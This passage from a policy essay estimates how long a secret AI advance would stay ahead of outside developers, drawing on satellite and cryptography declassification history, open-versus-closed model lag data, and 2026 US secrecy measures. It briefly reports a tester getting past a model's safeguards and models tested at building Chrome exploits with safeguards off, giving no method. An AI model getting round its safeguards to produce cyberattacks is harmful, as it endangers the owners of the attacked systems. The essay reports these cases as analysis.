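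| Cocks's method (RSA) | 1973 | 1977 | 3 years | 1997 | 20 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | 1994 | 4 years |
| GPS errors | 1990 | By 1995 | 5 years or less | 2000 | 5 years or more |

In all of these cases, officials or insiders acted only after outsiders had caught up. This fits the popular account better than the satellite case does, because the government released some satellite pictures years before anyone could buy equally sharp ones. But officials or insiders still took four to 21 years to act after outsiders caught up. Somebody also needed a reason to act, such as a conference talk or suspicion about DES, much as the CORONA release depended on Gore and the environmental scientists.

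GPS is the best example of a government giving up a control partly because outsiders had made it ineffective, and officials said so at the time. But they waited until they had a replacement. Similarly, they used exclusive purchases and voluntary requests instead of formally ordering satellite companies to stop taking pictures.

Once Diffie and Hellman published their idea for public-key cryptography, everyone had the knowledge GCHQ had been protecting, whether or not the agency ever admitted it. But a company with a satellite camera as sharp as the government's still can't supply the government's old photographs, so releasing them mattered much more to scientists and historians than GCHQ's disclosure did to people who wanted to encrypt their messages.

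Outsiders also needed much less to catch up in cryptography. A few academics could do the work with pencil, paper and ordinary computers, while a satellite company needed a rocket, a lot of money and, in the United States, a federal licence. Even so, differential cryptanalysis took sixteen years to appear in public, although anyone could study the full DES algorithm.

These numbers may not be typical of secret research. GCHQ's lead is known only because GCHQ admitted it. The table omits any discovery that an agency never disclosed, even after outsiders made it too, and the further delay in such cases would still be growing. It also omits secret discoveries that outsiders have not yet made, which would have the longest lags.

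## How long would a secret AI advance stay ahead of outside work?

How much a government gains by keeping a technical capability secret depends on the lag, L, before outsiders catch up and the delay, D, between when the government first has the capability and when officials release the secret. If D is longer than L, then for a period of D − L the government is protecting something outsiders already have, as GCHQ did for 21 years. If D is shorter, officials release the secret while secrecy could still have protected something.

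### Lag and delay

HEXAGON's mapping camera first flew in 1973, and the Soviet Union began selling sharper pictures in 1987, so L was 14 years. The American government released the camera's pictures in 2002, so D was 29 years. For the last 15 of those years, secrecy didn't stop anyone from getting pictures that good. It may still have had other uses, such as avoiding an argument with a country in the pictures, which aren't in the model.

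For AI, one widely used estimate of L is four months. Officials took eight years to release POPPY after somebody first proposed it, and fourteen to release GAMBIT and HEXAGON, which is 24 and 42 times that estimate. These ratios are only illustrative, because nobody outside government knows of a classified AI advance that has gone through such a process, and officials might move faster with one. But the whole delay for the satellites was much longer, because both declassification efforts began decades after they first flew.

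The exact lag makes less difference than one might expect.

| If outsiders needed | Eight years would be | Fourteen years would be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 times the lag | 42 times the lag |
| 9 months | 11 times the lag | 19 times the lag |
| 2 years | 4 times the lag | 7 times the lag |

Outsiders would have to take eight years to catch up before even the faster of the two release efforts would be quick enough.

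### How researchers measure the lag

The AI estimates compare closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Any outsider can use an open model from the day of its release, so that date is much like the date a satellite company started selling pictures.

The four-month estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026 its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson compared open and closed models on an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

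Test scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. They used a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap rose to six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model four months older. On the network attack, it matched one nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months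 through most of 2025. It warned against applying these results to other abilities.

Other estimates range from about two to eight months. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In July it found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from the previous December (CAISI, 2026). Barry used a version of Epoch's index limited to cyber tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest estimates are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December.

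| Open model (2026) | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January to May | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April | General | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, August | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December | Raschka |
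| Amazon Ergo, December | General | 175 days at release | Raschka |

The two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro differ only because time passed. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Nobody had released a better open model by 3 December, so the lag had grown by 29 days, to 93.

Measuring the lag back from an open model's release date can also hide how long a particular capability stayed exclusive. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, only 71 days behind closed models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark called WeirdML, reports that the same model took more than a year to match GPT-4. Both figures can be right, because by the time Llama came out it was level with closed models much newer than GPT-4. A government that had secretly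 built GPT-4 would care about the longer figure, because it would want to know when somebody else could do the same. Epoch's daily average mostly avoids this problem because it includes the waiting time between open releases.

Public tests also make open models look better than they are. Edwards and Emberson acknowledge that these models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test Epoch built itself, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

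Researchers cannot easily tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's average lag was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, while the gap AISI measured narrowed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare models across several years with one set of tests.

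### Models that companies hold back

A developer usually has a capability for some time before releasing it, and may never sell it to the public. Epoch and Raschka warn that their estimates miss such private leads.

The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not sell it (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Instead, the company gave access to dozens of organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems first. In June it restricted the successor, Mythos 5, to approved security organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and government partners. The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards (LeoDex, *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5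 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still debating how both models should be released.

OpenAI split GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September. The company says that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that only a small group of testers can use the full cyber functions. Somebody who tested only the public version would underestimate what OpenAI could do.

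Mythos Preview also gives some idea of how long the lead from a withheld capability lasts. It was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, so one might have expected outsiders to take longer than usual to catch up. In July they still looked far behind. In tests reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not in any.

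Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month and released its weights after a two-week safety review. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview 410 attempts each on the same set of Chrome flaws. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On this measure, outsiders had nearly matched a withheld model in under five months.

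Anthropic has an interest in these results, because it sells closed models and objects to GLM-5.3's weak safeguards. The match was also incomplete. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures, which put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at detecting flaws but well behind at exploiting them (54.4 per cent against 78.0). So outsiders had roughly caught up with what Anthropic was holding back in April, but not with what it was holding back in August.

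A short lead limits how long secrecy is useful, but the secrecy can still be valuable while the lead lasts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in those few months.

### What outsiders can copy

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but made its existence public. Competitors knew that such a model was possible and roughly what it could do, and after June they could pay to use Fable 5. They would have no such knowledge or access if a model were classified, so the measured lags may underestimate how long a secret model would stay ahead.

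The most direct way to learn from a published model is distillation, where a developer collects another model's answers and trains its own model on them. Many people in the industry think Chinese laboratories have relied on this, though several of the laboratories deny it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyber attacks. That would make sense if the published models refused to demonstrate such attacks, leaving Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, with little to copy. But GLM-5.3 did much better only a month later, so at least one other developer evidently had a way around this.

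A better test may be under way, because American companies have begun to hide more of how their models reason. In October, Anthropic also described stronger defences against distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in November, reports that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow from between three and six months to about nine if these measures work. A secret model would be even harder to copy, because outsiders could not query it. Nine months is therefore a more reasonable starting guess than four for a secret model that outsiders must match without help, although nobody has measured that case.

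The open-weight lag can also overestimate how long a secret lead lasts. It measures how long it takes for a capability to become available to everyone, but governments mostly want to keep secrets from particular rivals. A rival might match the capability in private, as Cocks and his colleagues at GCHQ had done before the American academics. If a foreign laboratory did this with a classified AI model, officials might keep protecting the secret, unaware that it had lost most of its value.

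If a government worked apart from the private laboratories, the outsiders would include the leading AI companies, which are often very close to one another. In April 2026, OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind Anthropic in building a model like Mythos, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. Yet OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, and AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. In November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra tied Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on one general index when Fable ran below its most expensive setting, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

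Hiding a result completely is also difficult. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), unreleased Claude models had found the results, and Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. The main attack is useless in practice. Researchers told NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

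Before the papers appeared, though, rumours had spread for days that an AI company had broken RSA, the encryption that protects online banking. Elon Musk repeated the story, as Metz recounts in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. In the terms officials used for satellites, only the "fact of" the discovery had leaked. Outsiders knew there was a result but were badly wrong about what it was.

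### Why a secret lead might shrink

Once researchers know that something is possible, they have a better idea of where to look. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering, but gave few details of how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a capable open model of the same kind. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). GLM-5.3 proved that prediction right within five months. Classification would slow the spread of ideas, since researchers could not publish or discuss them freely, but a rumour or one departing employee might still show outsiders where to look.

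The computation needed to catch up also falls quickly. In Epoch's database, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, has an index score of 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with less than a tenth of the computation used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Moonshot may have saved some of that computation by copying published models, which outside developers could not do with a secret one.

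Running the models has become cheaper too. On hacking tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could both solve every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for V4 Pro. Anthropic's researchers used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to combine two known flaws into a working attack, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

Many of the outsiders are also not subject to American secrecy rules. In December 2026 the best open model was Chinese, and the best American open model trailed it by about three months. Even if an American classification order stopped Amazon from publishing secret work it had done for the government, Moonshot could still make the same discovery and release it. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a direct challenge to the restrictions on Mythos, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source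 developers should also have such tools.

Chinese companies might not always release their models' weights so freely. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it released the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, and Alibaba already sells some of its Qwen models only as a service. If more companies delayed or withheld their weights, the public would wait longer for each capability. But the Chinese government, which is probably the rival American officials worry about most, might not have to wait at all.

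### Why it might grow

Outsiders also need computing power to use what they learn from published papers. Chinese companies rented advanced American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US Commerce Department tightened its rules. As a result, Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips. Tom's Hardware reports a widening gap on one index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. But the index's publishers had just changed its tests in a way that hurt the Chinese models, and on Raschka's index Kimi was only about three months behind Anthropic's models.

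If an advance depends mainly on a clever idea, a shortage of chips may not delay outsiders for long, as DeepSeek's work on R1 suggests. If it depends on training a far larger model than anyone else can afford, outsiders could know exactly how it was done and still be unable to repeat it. Such an advance would resemble GAMBIT's KH-8 camera, which companies still have not matched.

AI could also speed up AI research. A laboratory that used its best model to design the next one, and shared neither, would improve faster than its competitors, and its pace would increase as its models improved. Companies already use unreleased models for difficult research. Anthropic's cryptography results are one example. In another, according to Metz, an unreleased OpenAI system in early September solved a famous mathematical problem that carries a million-dollar prize. Both cases show that a company can do research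 with a tool that outsiders have never been able to test. They don't show that such models can greatly speed up the development of new AI systems, which also takes large experiments and a lot of computer time.

Secrecy might also let errors go unnoticed for longer. Anthropic asked outside cryptographers to check its drafts and then published the papers so that others could look for mistakes, whereas a classified project could consult only people with clearances.

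Suppose a secret laboratory starts four months ahead and works s times as fast as everyone else. After t months, outsiders will need another 4 + (s − 1)t months to match its latest work. After a year, the lag is a little over six months if the laboratory is 20 per cent faster, and 16 months if it is twice as fast. For the lag to reach eight years, the time officials took over POPPY, the laboratory would have to work five times as fast as everyone else for almost two years. Outsiders with models only a few months older would also have to get no similar help from them.

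## Would a state that controlled the leading AI laboratories have reason to declassify?

The American government built reconnaissance satellites first, with contractors such as Lockheed and Kodak working in secret. Companies began selling sharp pictures decades later, so in the 1970s the government had better satellite pictures than the public. In AI, private laboratories lead and the government is a customer. President Trump acknowledged this on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the defence and intelligence agencies to buy new models faster and close the "capability gap" between what the public could use and what their own staff had.

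A government that wanted the most advanced AI for itself would probably have to take over the leading laboratories or direct their work. Those laboratories are also the American organizations most likely to match a secret advance and publish it. If they worked for the government, officials would have less reason to declassify anything, at least until someone abroad caught up.

### Who would still be outside?

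Chinese developers such as Moonshot would be the strongest outsiders, since they are only months behind and American secrecy law does not bind them. A takeover would still hurt them if it removed American models from the market, leaving them fewer to copy.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC in October that three other rivals, Russia, Iran and North Korea, had significant technical capabilities in AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He may know of secret work, but no developer in those countries has published a model close to the best American or Chinese ones.

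American open-weight projects would be easier to stop. A government that controlled the big laboratories could prevent them from releasing new weights, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded, which developers anywhere could keep improving.

Universities have ideas for new methods but lack the computers to test them at the largest scale. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. An academic might still rediscover a secret training method, as Diffie and Hellman did with public-key cryptography, but would struggle to show that it worked on the largest models.

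The outsiders who remained would therefore be the ones Washington could influence least.

### What American law can reach

The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it, so it mostly cannot classify research that a company pays for and does on its own computers. In June Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Buying shares would probably not let the government classify a company's research, because a shareholder does not own it. Officials would have a better claim to control the research if they gained the power to decide who could see it.

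The executive order on classification also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, or to classify basic science that is not clearly related to national security. Work on an AI model that breaks into computers is clearly related to national security. It is less clear whether a better way of training any model is, since the same method might improve both a hacking tool and a tutoring program for children.

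Congress could write a stronger rule. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment anyone produces it, even a private person with no government contract. An AI version would face a First Amendment challenge, and the courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule would survive one. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

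Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can also order a private applicant to keep an invention secret if publication might harm national security, and it can renew the order every year. In 1978 it issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption device, but withdrew it within months after he protested publicly. An AI company can avoid these orders by keeping its method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

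Contracts give officials more power over companies that want government work. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use contract clauses to stop companies from switching off, degrading or secretly altering AI systems the military relied on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. These clauses are meant to keep the systems available. A classified contract could add a duty of secrecy, but only for the work it covered.

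Export controls have had the most dramatic effect so far. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone within hours. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown that night.

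The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government knew about and other public models could also find. By September, the company was selling an improved version, Fable 5.1.

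The Commerce Department did not publish its legal reasoning. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, it most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks the law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. It is much less clear that a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server is receiving an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not adequately cover it.

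Classification and patent secrecy orders have rules for ending secrecy. Officials must declassify information that no longer needs protection, and a patent secrecy order lapses after a year unless they renew it. Trade secrets and private letters about exports have no such deadline. A government that controlled the laboratories through shares, contracts and such letters might keep much of their work hidden without classifying it, and the rules on declassification would not apply to that work.

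### What Washington had done by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the government had not announced any order classifying frontier AI research, though it may have classified particular projects without saying so. Most of its known measures that year were voluntary for the companies, but officials kept parts of several secret.

| 2026 | Measure | Must companies comply? | What officials withheld |
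|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI | No | How they test models' hacking ability |
| 5 June | NSPM-11 on AI for national security | Only through contracts | A planned annex |
| 12 June | Export letter to Anthropic | Yes | The legal basis |
| 1 August | Framework for reviewing new models | No | The whole text |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | Nothing known |
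| 15 October | First meeting of the Super Intelligence Force | No | Details of its charter |

The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the NSA decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. Trump added that the order did not authorise the government to require a licence for publishing AI models. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if big developers declined to take part.

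In August the White House announced that its AI framework was ready but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026) pointed out that the big companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

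The government had also become less open about its own tests. CAISI, the federal centre that had estimated how far Chinese models trailed American ones, stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August Congress began asking why. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, which carries Associated Press reporting, adds that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Officials were therefore withholding their assessments of models, many of which companies were still selling.

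Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Clayton in charge. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The group coordinates policy across the government and must produce a report within 120 days of its first meeting, by mid-February 2027. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, it set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. One of them will work out how laboratories should warn the government about break-ins and failed safeguards.

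Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter also proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings. Clayton can classify information in his other job, but the government has not announced any plan for the group to run the laboratories or classify their research.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is similarly light. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of promises on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. By the end of November, some of the companies wanted more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that Congress let the government block the training or release of a model, and OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy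 of an Axios article, notes that Congress had passed no new laws. Amodei also wanted independent audits and outside evaluators inside the laboratories, which would be awkward to combine with classified research.

A government that took over the leading AI laboratories would find much of their work already hidden, because the companies keep many secrets themselves. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and its talks with some evaluators had reportedly moved on within days.

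### Which parts could it release?

Officials treated a satellite's existence, capabilities, design, pictures and targets as separate secrets. A secret AI programme would have rough counterparts to these, though some would be poor matches.

The government could hardly hide that it had taken over OpenAI or Anthropic, since millions of customers would notice. The NRO stayed out of the newspapers for its first ten years because it began as a covert office and had no customers. Officials could more easily hide one project inside a laboratory, or one unusually capable model. They might then worry, as Kennedy did, that admitting to it could force a rival to react. But a rival that has heard rumours may imagine something worse than the truth, which would be a reason to admit to the project.

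An enemy who knows a satellite's resolution knows what to hide from it. Similarly, a government that reveals what a secret AI model can do helps people defend their computers, but also shows rival developers what is possible. The government can't keep the model's capabilities entirely secret, because when officials tell a software company about a flaw so that it can be repaired, they also reveal that somebody was able to find it.

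The sharpness of a satellite's images depends largely on its mirror and its orbit, so its builders know fairly well before launch how sharp they will be. AI developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and they can miss things. The government therefore has a better reason to let outsiders test a secret model than it had to let them test a satellite's camera, though it could still limit the testing to people with security clearances.

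Training methods resemble the satellite designs, which the NRO guarded much longer than most of the old pictures. In 1997 the NRO's reviewers had to withhold any design detail that would save a foreign power a lot of money. Most useful training methods would be withheld under that rule, because saving money and computer time is often their whole purpose. Even old methods might not be much safer to release. Developers build new methods on old ones, so a technique from 2026 could still matter in a model from 2031, much as a drawing of the first KH-11 might still reveal how its successors work.

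But AI methods are harder to keep secret than satellite designs. An engineer can take the main idea to a new employer or another country without copying any files. Once outsiders use the same method, officials would struggle to explain how releasing it could do harm.

**Weights** have no quite comparable equivalent in satellite reconnaissance. The CORONA photographs showed what the Soviet Union looked like in the 1960s, but nobody could use them to take new ones. Anyone with enough computing power can run released weights, retrain them for another purpose and remove their safeguards. Cheney's objection that a release is permanent applies to both, but a mistake with weights could do much more damage. The government can instead let people use a model on government computers and withdraw that access later, as Anthropic did within hours in June.

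Old weights should also lose their danger faster than old photographs lost their sensitivity. If outsiders take about nine months to match a secret model, a three-year-old model would add little to what they can already download. But hardly anyone would want it by then. Scientists asked for the CORONA film because no modern satellite could photograph the 1960s, whereas most people with a newer, better model would have no use for an old one. Historians and researchers studying how AI models have changed might still ask for old models, but they would be a much smaller group than the people who wanted the satellite pictures, and they would be unlikely to have a vice president among them, as that group did.

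Reviewing the weights would be difficult too. Officials could read the CORONA documents line by line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers. A model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data, so if developers had trained it on intelligence reports, no reviewer could be certain that it would never reproduce them.

The comparison with satellites is closest for how the government used its models. Outsiders can build an equally good model without learning which networks the government attacked with its own, just as a company can buy a sharp camera without learning what the CIA wanted to photograph. The government would probably keep secret the names of countries that helped and its choice of hacking targets, as it did with the KH-7 pictures of Israel. Uses inside the United States might come out sooner if people went to court over surveillance.

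### Who would ask for a release?

The NRO's military customers helped end the secrecy about its name in 1992, because soldiers could not easily train with satellites they were not allowed to know about. In NSPM-11, Trump dealt with a similar problem by telling agencies to make frontier models widely available to national security staff and to share models and data across their secure networks. If this works, officials will have the tools they need, so they will have no reason to ask for a public release.

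The needs of civilian users may be a stronger reason to declassify. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Few people at a rural hospital have a security clearance, so the government would have to give them unclassified tools. They could use a model, however, without knowing how its developers had trained it.

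Members of Congress have complained about the lack of a clear policy. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. Representative Lori Trahan later told CNN that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Like the senators who wanted to re-examine intelligence spending after the Cold War, these lawmakers have a practical reason to want information. Secret briefings might satisfy some of them, but not those who want voters to see how the government judges AI models.

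Scientists had an unusually strong case for declassification in the 1990s, because they wanted old photographs of ice and forests that officials no longer needed. AI researchers would often want something the government was still using. Officials could give a few of them clearances, as the CIA did with its environmental scientists, without giving the rest access. Researchers could also use Chinese open models, which would make them less likely to campaign for the release of American ones.

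If businesses around the world came to depend on Chinese AI because the best American models were secret, Washington might worry enough to put American models back on sale. The main argument for the 1992 law that let American companies sell sharper satellite pictures was similar: customers would otherwise buy French and Russian ones. The AI companies' investors, some of whom expect valuations above a trillion dollars, would surely press for sales too. But the 1992 law only allowed companies to build new cameras and did not release any of the old secret pictures. A government under commercial pressure might likewise sell a good model but keep its best one secret, along with the methods behind both.

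A release also needs a willing official, such as Martin Faga at the NRO. Clayton's public remarks so far give little sign that he is one. He has stressed the danger of espionage and warned that people can use open models for "nefarious" purposes. But in 1992 Faga sought only to admit that the NRO existed, and he kept most of its secrets. An official could be as cautious as Clayton about model weights and still publish the rules for testing models.

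### The argument over a secret project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AI project in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of one by 2027 or 2028, with the most important researchers working in a secure facility. He argued that start-ups could not protect their model weights and best ideas from Chinese spies, and that if these were stolen, the United States would lose the lead that might give it time to make very powerful AI safe. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

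Aschenbrenner was right that the laboratories attract spies of some kind. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research. The charge is unproven, and Clayton did not claim that a foreign state was involved. Government control may not solve the problem. William Kampiles had worked for the CIA before he sold the KH-11 manual, and the Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal computer systems would make those systems a target.

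In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) wanted public ownership for a different reason. He compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objected to leaving it in the hands of "oligarchs". Secrecy would fit badly with that argument, because voters can't hold a government to account for research they aren't allowed to know about.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AI in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They thought China would see an American attempt to dominate the world through AI as a threat to its survival and would try to stop it, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with attacks on data centres. Secrecy would not help much, because the data centres would be too large to hide. They called the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual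 assured destruction.

A weak point in their argument is that rivals can see a data centre from orbit but not what is running inside it. They may not know whether a project is close to success or years away, so they could attack too early or too late. Secrecy would make that uncertainty worse, which gives a government a reason to reveal some of its work even if nobody has matched it. In 1972, American officials considered revealing CORONA for a related purpose, to build confidence in an arms agreement.

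Others object to government control in principle. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people call for central control or public ownership in every technological revolution, always in the name of goals such as safety and security. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought worried that a single Western project would concentrate too much power. They were also unsure it would be more secure, because merging the laboratories would leave fewer places to protect but might provoke more determined attempts at theft.

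Aschenbrenner and his critics argue mostly from nuclear history, and neither he nor Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the declassification of satellites. The nuclear comparison suits a debate about who should build the most powerful AI and how rivals would respond. It is less useful for predicting when secrecy would end, because the US government still protects many details of nuclear weapon design after eighty years, even though several other countries have worked them out independently.
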